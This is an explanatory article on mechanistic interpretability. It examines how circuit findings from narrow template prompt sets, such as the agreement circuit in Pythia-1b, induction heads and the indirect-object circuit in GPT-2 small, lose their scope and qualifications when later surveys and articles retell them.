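# How Circuit Findings from Narrow Prompt Sets Were Retold as General Mechanisms

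## What a circuit result covers and what can be lost when it is retold

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It takes in a passage split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well that token would continue the passage. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are built from a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a block of artificial neurons that processes each position separately. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's output by what these components do. One of their main products is the circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that they think is responsible for a given behaviour.

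From 2022 on, researchers published circuits for a range of behaviours, such as picking the right name to end a sentence and comparing two years. Most studied one model and a few sentence patterns, and their papers often said so. Other people then described the results in citations, surveys, courses, encyclopedia entries and news stories. These retellings are usually much shorter than the papers, so they leave out some of the conditions. The conditions matter a great deal because of how researchers find circuits.

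### One circuit, step by step

After "The keys to the cabinet" a writer of English continues with "are", and after "The key to the cabinet" with "is". Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, looked for the components behind this choice in Pythia-1b, a small research model with 128 attention heads and about 131,000 neurons. Their yardstick amounts to the logit difference, the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong answer:

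LD = logit(right answer) − logit(wrong answer)

Over 192 pairs of test sentences it averaged 3.48, which makes the right verb typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one.

To find out which components produce that preference, researchers interfere with them. Activation patching replaces a component's output on one prompt with its output on another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method as three runs. The first runs the model on one prompt and stores its components' outputs. The second uses a prompt that differs in an important word. The third repeats the second with a stored output pasted in. If pasting a head's output from the "keys" sentence into the run on the "key" sentence pushes the prediction from "is" towards "are", that head carries information about grammatical number.

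Ablation replaces a component's output with an uninformative value to see what changes. The simplest value is zero, but Wang, Variengien and colleagues got noisy results with it in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) and instead used the component's average output over a set of similar sentences. Averaging removes information that varies among the sentences, such as which name comes next, but keeps information they share, such as the fact that a name comes next.

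Yao and colleagues found a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at the subject position respond to plural nouns, the head copies the signal for grammatical number to the end of the prompt, and eight neurons there make verb forms more or less likely. Patching the whole circuit from the partner sentence moved the average from 3.48 to −2.29, which is 83% of the shift produced by swapping the noun. Ablating the circuit cut the average by 78%, to 0.76.

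### Why researchers use templates

The cabinet sentences come from a template, a fixed sentence pattern whose slots researchers fill with different names, places or objects. Templates produce the matched pairs of prompts that patching needs, because patching can only trace what differs between two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in outputs from the same phrase in Italian shows where the model represents the language of the prompt, while patching in outputs from "The Louvre is in" shows where it handles the landmark. Using a prompt about the Louvre in Italian would mix the two effects. Patching also misses what the prompts share, so swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a sentence about who leads which country will not reveal the components that register that the answer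 is a country.

Templates also keep the scoring simple. The logit difference compares two tokens at one position, so the right and wrong answers should each be a single token. Averaging over hundreds of prompts, position by position, also requires the prompts to line up. For this reason, Wang and colleagues filled 15 templates with names, places and objects that were each one token long. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) present a method for prompts of unequal length and remark that realistic datasets are "not nearly this templatic".

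The name of a task can make a circuit finding sound broader than it is. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that a task is a human concept, which a circuit study defines only through a dataset. The concept is almost always wider than the dataset. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) used sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" as their case study, where any two-digit ending above 32 is right. They also found related tasks that activate the same circuit, but "greater-than" covers prices, ages, negative numbers and fractions too. Wang and colleagues used the label "indirect object identification" (IOI) for completing "John gave a drink to" with the other name mentioned. The label would fit "John gave Mary a drink" just as well, but none of their templates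 has that form.

Heimersheim and Nanda say that patching supports no statement about behaviour outside the prompts tested, so whether a circuit found on one template holds for the rest of the task has to be tested separately. The results so far disagree. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four common tasks and looked for a circuit on each. Of 136 pairs of variants, only 43 had circuits that worked in both directions; 86 worked in one direction and 7 in neither. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small and found that the templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. Since nobody can list every template, they doubt that a comprehensive circuit for a task is attainable. By contrast, the Pythia-1b circuit kept most of its effect on three further sentence patterns and on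 80 sentences from Wikipedia, though it failed on a template with an added adverb.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from measuring different things. Wu and colleagues compared which connections the circuits contain, while Yao and colleagues measured one circuit's effect on the output. These measures can give different results. In the data of Rai and colleagues, circuits that transferred in both directions had a median overlap of 0.54, not much higher than the 0.45 for those that transferred in neither. On either measure, the name of the task is a poor guide to how widely the circuit applies.

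### What the percentages measure

Many papers sum up a circuit in one percentage, usually a measure of faithfulness: how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour on the tested prompts. Write F(M) for the average logit difference of the full model M, and F(C) for the average when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit C. Wang and colleagues define faithfulness by the gap

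|F(M) − F(C)|

which should be small. For their circuit it was 0.46 against a full-model value of 3.56, or 13%, and so the circuit recovered 87%. Rai and colleagues use a variant that subtracts a baseline, the score F(∅) that remains when every component runs on a contrasting prompt:

(F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

Here 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no better than the baseline. The two methods give the same percentage only if the circuit is perfect or the baseline is zero.

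Completeness asks whether the circuit contains everything the model uses for the behaviour. Suppose a model has two identical mechanisms side by side, either of which is enough. A researcher who finds one of them has a faithful circuit and half an explanation. The test is to remove the same parts K from the circuit and from the full model, and to compare what is left:

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

This should stay small for every choice of K. In the example, removing the mechanism that the researcher found leaves the circuit with no working mechanism, while the model still has its spare. A circuit of only 20 components has more than a million possible choices of K, so researchers test a sample.

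These numbers depend on choices that rarely appear outside the methods section. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had tested their circuits in exactly the same way. The result can even depend on whether scores are averaged before or after they are converted to percentages. In an invented example with two prompts, the full model scores 4 and 0.5, and the circuit scores 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average score by the model's gives 89%, while averaging the percentages for the two prompts gives 138%.

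A high score also doesn't show that the circuit is a single mechanism or that it is specific to one task. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with a different task, recalling which object is in which box, the standard procedure returned a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on recall. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied circuits built from whole attention heads and neuron blocks. They found that ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by about as much as ablating another task's circuit.

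### Five questions for a retelling

The scope of a result is the set of models, prompts and measures for which researchers have shown it. A qualification is a statement by the authors that limits the result's scope or certainty. Five questions help establish how much of the scope and qualifications a retelling has kept.

1. Does it name the model? Sometimes even the model's name is too little. Early in the training of Pythia-1b two other heads carried the number signal, and the head in the final circuit took the lead only later.
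2. Does it identify the prompts tested? Strictly this means the prompt distribution, the full set of inputs with their relative frequencies. In practice a sample sentence and the word "template" go a long way.
3. Does it give the share of behaviour explained, and the measure? The 78% and 83% for the agreement circuit are not faithfulness scores, since Yao and colleagues chose other measures.
4. Does it mention the tests that failed?
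5. Does it keep the strength of the verb? "Suggests", "shows" and "is" commit a writer to different things. Hanna and colleagues write that their results "suggest" a mechanism that is active across diverse contexts. Without that word, a cautious inference becomes a finding.

A retelling has to be compared with the body of the paper, because introductions also simplify. Yao and colleagues write in their introduction that they describe "a complete subject-to-prediction circuit", meaning a path from the noun to the verb. Several pages later, they write that they do not regard it as the complete agreement mechanism. Both statements are defensible, but someone who read only the introduction could easily conclude that the circuit is the whole mechanism.

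An invented retelling might read, "Language models use a single attention head to make verbs agree with their subjects." This sentence generalizes from one model to language models as a whole and omits that all the prompts were in English. It also leaves out the 18 neurons and the percentages, which show that the head on its own accounts for only about two thirds of the effect (67% by ablation, 68% by patching). The adverb template is missing, as is a second head that still carries a weaker number signal. The verb "use" also drops the qualification that Yao and colleagues present this as a sparse picture of one route through the model.

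One version that answers all five questions is more than three times as long: "In the fully trained Pythia-1b, one attention head and 18 neurons appear to carry most of the signal for choosing a singular or plural verb (78% by ablation, 83% by patching) in several types of English sentence, though not in one with an added adverb."

### Leaving scope out and claiming too much

A survey that cites hundreds of papers has little room to describe each one, so its author might say only that "Researchers have found circuits for subject–verb agreement." That sentence is true, but it leaves out the model, the prompts, the percentage and any failed test. It would still be true if the circuit failed on every untested sentence pattern, whereas the invented sentence about language models would then be false because it is a general claim.

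To check a retelling, we can suppose that the result holds only where it was tested and ask whether the retelling is still correct. If so, the writer has omitted scope; if not, the writer has generalised beyond the evidence. These need separate counts because either can occur without the other. For example, "In Pythia-1b, one attention head settles agreement in every English sentence" names the model but is still an overclaim. Counting the two together would treat every one-line citation as an error and make the literature look far more careless than it is.

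Authors shorten their own results in the same way. Yao and colleagues explain in a footnote that they study subject–verb number agreement but will often just write "agreement". The greater-than paper has only "GPT-2" in its title, but its abstract specifies GPT-2 small, the smallest version. Neither abbreviation is a claim about other kinds of agreement or larger models.

Some sentences are hard to judge as true or false because they don't state their scope. "GPT-2 finds the indirect object by discarding the repeated name" has no "all" or "always", so a reader can take it as a remark about the sentences studied or as a general law. Counting all or none of these sentences as false would distort the total, so they need their own category.

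Even an honest abbreviation can still mislead readers. A specialist who reads "the agreement circuit" may remember which model and templates were studied, but a newcomer won't know. If the newcomer then writes a summary from the short version alone, they may present the result as general without intending to.

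## 2022: Induction heads and the claim about in-context learning

Language models predict the later parts of a text better than its beginning. In March 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic suggested in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that one type of attention head, the induction head, might produce most of this improvement in models of any size. They had strong evidence for very small models and weaker evidence for large ones, and they published a table of grades showing the difference.

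"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured the heads' contribution on ordinary text instead of templates. The qualifications most likely to be lost in a retelling are therefore the size of the models and the meaning of "in-context learning".

### How an induction head works

If a text contains the token A followed by B, and A appears again later, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, for example, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice. Once a model has developed induction heads, it is therefore more likely to predict "Dursley" after the third "Mrs", and it does worse than before when the name turns out to be "Potter".

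The process takes two attention heads in different layers:

1. At B, a previous-token head in an earlier layer copies information from the position just before. B's position now holds a record that A preceded it.
2. At the second A, the induction head compares the current token with the records at all earlier positions. The record at B matches, so B's position gets most of the head's attention.
3. The head copies B from there and raises its logit.

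One layer is not enough, because an attention head selects positions by their content, and without the first step B's position contains no information about A. The rule works for any A and B, so the pair doesn't need to have appeared in training. The same group had reported these heads less than three months earlier, in transformers with two layers of attention and no neuron blocks. They also saw signs of a different mechanism in GPT-2 that produces the same result, in which an earlier head copies the position of the first A and the induction head attends to the position after it.

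Tracing this wiring in large models is hard, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on nonsense. They generate 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, and repeat the sequence four times. A head qualifies if it attends to the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current one (prefix matching) and raises the logits of the tokens it attends to (copying). For a random sequence r₁, r₂, … and its repeat r₁′, r₂′, …, the prefix-matching score is

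score = average over i of attention(rᵢ′ → rᵢ₊₁)

where attention is a share between 0 and 1. Random tokens rule out heads that only favour words that tend to go together.

The simple rule is incomplete even in tiny models. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, replicated the finding in two-layer models and described the results in a comment published with the paper. He replaced each head's attention with the idealised rule and measured how much of the head's contribution remained. The rule preserved 99% of the previous-token head's contribution but only about 65% of the induction head's. Allowing the rule to also match two tokens in a row recovered another 10%, which left about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained.

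### Two meanings of in-context learning

In few-shot learning, a prompt contains a few worked examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, and the model has to complete a new one. Researchers usually report the share it gets right. This is what most people mean by in-context learning, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledge, but they measured something else:

in-context learning score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50

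The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so lower is better. A score of −0.4 means the model typically gives the actual next token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

This score reflects anything in the earlier text that helps prediction, from a set of worked examples to a recurring name. Olsson and colleagues liked that it didn't depend on a choice of tasks, but conceded that it could not isolate particular behaviours. The score is far from what "in-context learning" usually means. They found that, after the early part of training, it was about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), whereas few-shot ability improves with size.

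### Six arguments of unequal strength

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models and ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. Their first argument is that induction heads formed at the same time as in-context learning improved. In every model with more than one layer, both changes happened in a short stretch of early training, when the improvement in prediction from token 50 to token 500 jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. One-layer models showed neither change.

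For the second argument, the researchers altered the architecture so that each position could carry information about the token before it, which made the previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models then made the jump too, and two-layer models made it earlier. This is better evidence than timing alone because the researchers changed the architecture and the jump changed as a result. However, they trained altered models with only one and two layers.

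The third argument is the strongest. Ablating induction heads in small attention-only models removed almost all in-context learning. It also reduced in-context learning in small models with MLP layers, but that result is harder to interpret because MLP layers can combine the outputs of several heads.

The other three arguments extend the case to large models. The fourth is that some heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that copied random tokens also did more abstract things. One helped with translation, and another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on the kinds of word. This second head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the right kind. The fifth argument is that the known mechanism could produce such behavior if it matched meanings instead of exact tokens. The sixth is that small and large models look so alike on all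 these measurements that the same mechanism is the simplest explanation.

Olsson and colleagues graded the combined evidence as follows:

| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with neuron blocks | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

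The "medium" rating in the last cell looks generous. The examples of abstract heads show what such heads can do, but provide little evidence of how much in-context learning they account for, and the argument from similarity is an analogy. The remaining evidence is mainly the timing, and for the large models the team had only 14 or 15 snapshots of training. They pointed out that something else might have formed at the same moment. For example, models might learn at that point to combine heads across layers, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible.

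The paper's abstract describes "preliminary and indirect evidence" that induction heads "might constitute" the mechanism for most in-context learning in large models. Later the researchers write, "we do not have ablations for our full-scale models", and explain that the computation required grows faster than model size. The headings are bolder. The one for the main part of the paper introduces arguments that induction heads "are the mechanism for the majority of in-context learning", so someone who skims the paper could come away with the claim and miss the hedges.

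### Do these heads explain few-shot learning?

Two later studies tested few-shot learning directly in larger models and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, studied the open models Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked the heads by prefix matching on random tokens, ablated the top 1% or 3% by replacing their outputs with averages, and compared the damage with that from ablating random heads in the same layers.

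In one task the model had to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated a pair, like X H X H, and "Bar" otherwise. In another it had to separate fruit–animal pairs from furniture–profession pairs, and the examples never shared a word pairing with the question in a way that would allow simple copying. Guessing gives 50%. With ten examples in the prompt, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Model and task | Full model | Top 1% of induction heads ablated | Random 1% ablated | Top 3% of induction heads ablated | Random 3% ablated |
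|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

The heads matter for these tasks, but how much they matter varies widely. In Llama-3-8B, removing about ten of the 1,024 heads eliminated most of the gain over guessing on letters but hardly any of it on word pairs.

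Crosbie and Shutova also used ordinary language tasks, measuring how much ten examples in the prompt improved performance over none. When the task was to tell subjective from objective sentences, ablating the top 1% of induction heads in Llama-3-8B cut that benefit by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. When the task was to judge the sentiment of film reviews, ablating the induction heads eliminated the benefit. In hate-speech detection, however, ablating them did no more harm than ablating random heads.

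They then left the heads in place and blocked only the attention that the induction rule predicts. On the letter task in Llama-3-8B, blocking it in the top 1% of heads lowered accuracy to 65.3%, so most of the damage came from losing that attention pattern. They cautioned that showing a mechanism matters does not show that it is the only one, and they expected that researchers might find others.

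*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with a rival, function-vector heads, in 12 models from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function-vector head carries a compact representation of the task, such as "give the opposite". To find these heads, researchers average a head's output over prompts for one task. They then run the model on prompts with shuffled example answers, replace the head's output with that average, and measure how much the right answer's score rises.

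The two types were mostly separate. Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads on each measure and found no overlap in seven models and 5–15% in the other five. But the scores were correlated, and function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. To separate the effects, they ablated the strongest induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, then did the reverse. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples each.

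In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads in this way did about as little harm as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads still caused large losses. The two types mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

Yin and Steinhardt think that earlier studies attributed to induction heads effects that came from heads scoring well on both measures. Crosbie and Shutova did not separate out these heads, which probably explains part of the conflict between the two papers. Blocking the induction pattern doesn't fully rule out this explanation, because on the letter task it also stopped heads from attending to the example labels, which function-vector heads may need.

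The experiment shows that heads which mainly copy add little to few-shot accuracy in larger models, but it does not rule out a larger role for induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt chose function-vector heads for their effect on few-shot tasks and induction heads for their behaviour on nonsense text. That choice favours function-vector heads, even though the tasks used to test the heads were different from those used to choose them. A head that acts as both kinds is still an induction head by the 2022 definition.

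In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads had begun as induction heads, and they saw none change in the other direction. They speculate that learning to copy helps a model develop the more abstract mechanism. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads formed, which fits both this idea and the timing that Olsson and colleagues reported.

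### Which claims gained support

The narrow claim, that many models contain heads that complete repeated sequences, has held up well. Tom Lieberum, then a student at the University of Amsterdam, reported likely examples in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo alongside the original paper. Wang and colleagues also found induction heads in the IOI circuit, in an unexpected role. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether a model uses the same heads to copy common and rare inputs. All the induction heads in Pythia-1b, and seven of eight in Pythia-410m, belonged to the shared core of the copying circuit.

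The claim about loss also gained support. When Yin and Steinhardt repeated their ablations with the 2022 measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters. Olsson and colleagues lacked this kind of causal evidence for their larger models. However, the gap narrowed as the models grew, and the comparison does not show that induction heads account for most in-context learning. That claim therefore remains unproven for large models, even on the measure Olsson and colleagues chose.

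The broad claim has lost ground as an account of few-shot learning. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same ranking in three more models. Ablating function-vector heads hurt performance more on 19 few-shot tasks, while ablating induction heads had a larger effect on the loss difference. Models that gained layers during training, or ran the same layers repeatedly, relied more on induction heads than the standard model did.

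Later work gives more support to a related idea. Olsson and colleagues suspected that large models use a looser form of induction, which matches similar items instead of identical ones. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes something close to this in Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. When the prompt contains labelled sentences, heads in the middle layers write information about each example into its label. At the new sentence, other heads find the labels whose stored class matches and read them out. The paper calls these other heads "in effect, induction heads keyed on a class". It covers only sentence labelling and explicitly excludes instructions, long-form tasks and prompts with many classes. Such heads would support the 2022 idea about the mechanism, but they count as induction heads under the 2022 definition only if they also copy random tokens.

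*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found that different families of models with about a billion parameters use different circuits for induction. This finding and the second route in GPT-2 suggest that it is much safer to generalise that models have induction heads than that they share the same induction circuit.

### How later writers described the result

An online encyclopedia's article on neural network circuits describes induction heads as "primarily responsible for in-context learning". It names no model or measure, expresses no uncertainty, and cites the group's 2021 paper on tiny models but not the 2022 one. The sentence makes a general claim rather than just omitting the scope, since it would be false if the result held only for the small attention-only models where the evidence was strongest. Most readers will also take "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, where later evidence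 supports the claim least. Further down, the article mentions only a correlation between the heads and the sudden improvement during training, which is much closer to the evidence for large models.

Singh (2026), in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, a survey of attention mechanisms, writes that Olsson and colleagues provided six lines of evidence that induction heads "are a primary mechanism". This is a weaker claim than the encyclopedia's, since there can be several primary mechanisms. But Singh still changes "might constitute" to "are" and treats six arguments of very different strength as equal. Singh does give the main limit in the summary at the end of the chapter: the evidence is strongest in small models, and nobody has established that it extends to the largest ones.

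Singh's statement that many circuits are "universal across models of different sizes and training runs" is harder to defend. He credits it to the 2021 paper, which covered attention-only models with one and two layers. Even the 2022 study of 34 models could not have shown that circuits recur across training runs, because the team trained each model only once.

A short summary can avoid this kind of error. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports in half a sentence that Olsson and colleagues "connected" the emergence of the heads to the jump in in-context learning. This omits nearly all the scope but claims nothing false. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) discuss induction heads in three case studies in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety. In the first, they write that the heads "help enable in-context prediction" by copying, and add that later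 work treats them as parts of larger networks of features.

Judged by the five questions, the retellings compare as follows:

| Retelling | Model | Text or prompts | Share and measure | Weak or missing evidence | Strength of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia article | No | No | "Primarily", no measure | No | "Are" |
| Singh, main passage | No | No | "A primary", no measure | No | "Are" |
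| Singh, chapter summary | Small models | No | No | Yes | "Partly causal evidence" |
| *Spectral Probe-Circuits* | No | No | No | No | "Connected" |
| Barez and colleagues, first case study | No | No | No | No | "Help enable" |
| Crosbie and Shutova | No | No | Measure, no share | Yes | "Might be" |
| Yin and Steinhardt | Yes, but too narrow | No | Measure, no share | No | "Hypothesized" |

Most rows have more gaps than answers, but most of these retellings are still fair. The retellings differ largely in their choice of verb. Crosbie and Shutova do especially well on the point that later proved decisive, because they explain that the 2022 paper measured falling loss, while they measure few-shot accuracy. They also note that Olsson and colleagues only inspected an example of abstract pattern matching and ran no experiments to verify it.

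A retelling can also make a result look narrower than it was. Yin and Steinhardt write that Olsson and colleagues studied attention-only models with one to three layers, but the study also included models with neuron blocks and up to 40 layers. This makes the difference in scale between the two studies look larger than it is, and they give that difference as one reason for their different findings. They also cite the 2022 paper for the view that induction heads are the key mechanism for few-shot learning, although they explain elsewhere that it used a different measure.

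## 2022: The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small and its authors' reservations

Olsson and colleagues had studied one kind of attention head across 34 models. In the autumn of 2022, Wang and colleagues from Redwood Research instead studied one behaviour in one model, indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, and tried to explain the whole computation from prompt to prediction. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John". They wanted to know which heads cause this, and how.

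The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small became one of the most studied circuits in the field. The researchers who found it had many doubts about it, and they described some in the paper and others in forum posts that fewer people have probably read.

### One sentence through the circuit

Wang and colleagues sum up the model's method in three steps:

1. Find all the names so far (John, Mary, John).
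2. Discard any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

The circuit behind these steps contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Record at "and" that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to "and" |
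| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from the first "John" |
| Name-mover | 3 | Attend from "to" to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name-mover | 2 | Work against the right answer |
| Backup name-mover | 8 | Make up for the name movers if these are missing |

The chain starts at the second "John", where duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and induction heads attend to "and", the word after it. The induction heads can find "and" because previous-token heads have recorded there which word came before it. Wang and colleagues found that later heads use the induction heads' output, like that of the duplicate-token heads, as a signal of where the first "John" stood. Induction heads as originally described would instead raise the logit of "and". Wang and colleagues did not investigate how the induction heads produce the position signal.

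At the last word, "to", the S-inhibition heads collect this information (S stands for the subject, here John). On average they give 51% of their attention to the second "John", and the information they copy from there makes the name movers attend less to the first "John". The name movers then attend to "Mary" instead and copy that name.

The S-inhibition heads could be passing on which name to avoid or which place to avoid. To separate the two, the team replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Some had random names in the same places, and others had the two names swapped. The results came close to a simple sum:

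logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Position is 1 if the heads carry the original position signal and −1 if they carry the opposite one. Name is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. Position counts for more than twice as much as name, so "discard any name that occurs more than once" is a rather loose paraphrase. Most of the effect comes from steering attention away from a position in the sentence, whichever name is there.

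The team traced the chain backward with a finer form of activation patching that they call path patching. Path patching sends one head's altered output to one chosen destination and holds the other attention heads at their original values, so it measures the direct influence of one component on another. The team first looked for heads that directly affect the logits, then for heads that affect where those heads attend, and so on back to the start of the sentence.

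Two of the classes don't fit the three steps. The negative name movers make the model worse at the task. Ablating both raised the circuit's average logit difference from about 3.1 to 4.07. The team found the backup name movers when it ablated all three name movers to check that it had missed nothing. It expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over.

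Wang and colleagues added eight of these backups to the circuit. Four behave much like ordinary name movers, while the other four behave differently, for example by copying both names equally. The team kept heads whose effect exceeded 2%, a cut-off they call arbitrary, so the total of 26 heads is partly a matter of choice. They add that the exact choice of backups makes little difference to how the circuit behaves.

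They suspected that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to cope without them. The evidence since then is mixed. Nanda discussed the paper with three of its authors in a video, *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*. One commenter on the video had looked for compensation in GPT-Neo, a model of the same size apparently trained without dropout. Ablating three of its induction heads normally improved its predictions, but made them worse if a fourth had already been ablated. The commenter concluded that compensation still occurs without dropout, though to a lesser extent.

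### The sentences behind the result

The team wrote 15 templates and filled them in to make prompts such as "Friends David and Elizabeth found a bone at the school. David gave it to". They drew names from a list of 100 English first names, and places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. Each template has two versions, one repeating the first name and one repeating the second.

These sentences are very similar. In every template, "and" joins two names, one of the two people is the subject of a later clause, and the prompt stops after "to". Thirteen templates are about giving, and two end in "said to". No template uses a pronoun for a person, includes a third person or mentions the receiver twice.

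To ablate a head, the team replaced its output with its average over a second set of sentences, in which a third person does the giving: "Then, John and Mary went to the store. Anna gave a drink to". They explain in a companion post, *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object*, that they had first averaged over the IOI sentences themselves. This removed the information about which name was repeated but kept the information that a name was repeated. As a result, ablating the duplicate-token and induction heads seemed to do little harm, even though these heads detect the repeated name. The second set avoids this problem because its sentences use three different names.

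This episode shows how much a circuit can depend on the sentences used for ablation as well as on the test sentences. If the team had kept the first averages, they might have published a circuit in which those heads looked unimportant.

### Two results of 87%

The circuit's faithfulness figure of 87% comes from average logit differences of 3.56 for the full model and 3.10 for the circuit. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so the odds in favour of the right name fall by more than 13%, from about 35 to 1 to about 22 to 1.

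The 87% recovery comes from the 26 heads plus every neuron block in the model, because Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads in this test. Ablating the first neuron block in the full model reversed the sign of the logit difference, so the model rated the wrong name as more likely. Ablating all the later blocks together also reversed the sign, taking the logit difference to −1.1, although none of them seemed very important individually.

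Judged by faithfulness alone, a smaller circuit did even better than the team's. The team calls it the naive circuit. It lacks the negative and backup heads and some of the induction and duplicate-token heads. It has half as many heads as the team's circuit, yet it came within 0.1 of the full model's score, or about 97% of it.

The case for the larger, 26-head circuit depends on a completeness test, which removes the same parts from the circuit and the full model and compares what is left. When the team removed randomly chosen parts or a whole class of heads, the larger circuit stayed close to the full model, but the naive circuit did not.

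The team then tried to make its own circuit fail. A greedy search built up a set of heads, K, to remove from both the circuit and the full model, choosing each head from ten random candidates to widen the gap between the two. The largest gap it found was 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The intact circuit happens to reproduce the same percentage of the behaviour, but here 87% measures how far the circuit diverges from the model after both lose the same few heads. The two then differ only in the heads that the team left out of the circuit, so those heads must be able to affect the behaviour strongly.

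The greedy search was looking for bad cases among about 67 million possible choices of K, which makes this failure less surprising. But completeness must hold for every K, so the circuit fails. The naive circuit failed the greedy test about as badly. The sets the search found were hard to interpret. One contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head, and the team could not say what the circuit was missing.

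A third criterion, minimality, requires that each head be needed. All 26 heads passed, some barely. For two of the backup heads, the team could show an effect of only 0.04, about 1% of the original logit difference, and only after removing all the name movers and negative heads.

Averages can hide errors as well. If the circuit's logit difference is 2 too high on one sentence and 2 too low on the next, the average is exactly right, and the circuit looks perfectly faithful although it is wrong both times. One of the paper's reviewers raised this problem, according to a commenter on *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object* who had helped the team reply to the reviews. The commenter thinks the average is the right measure for this task, but says the circuit does not do well when researchers measure its error sentence by sentence.

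### Repeating the other name

If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating the right answer should make it err more often. The team tested this by adding a short sentence about the receiver, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the sentence in which John gives her something. As a control, they used the subject's name in the added sentence instead, so "John" occurs three times and "Mary" once.

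| Sentences | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original templates | 3.55 | 0.49 | 0.7% |
| Subject's name once more | 3.64 | 0.59 | 0.4% |
| Receiver's name once more | 1.23 | 0.36 | 23.4% |

Repeating the receiver's name cuts the logit difference by about two thirds, as one would expect from the circuit, and the control shows that the extra sentence doesn't cause the drop. This was a real but modest success for the explanation. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, given enough effort. In the companion post, they say that one of them took about an hour to find them using the circuit.

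The same numbers also show that the three steps don't fully describe the model. Both names now occur twice, so a model that followed the steps literally would discard both and have no basis for ranking one above the other. GPT-2 small still ranked the right name higher more than three times out of four. It must be using something the three steps don't include, perhaps the order of the names or how often each appears.

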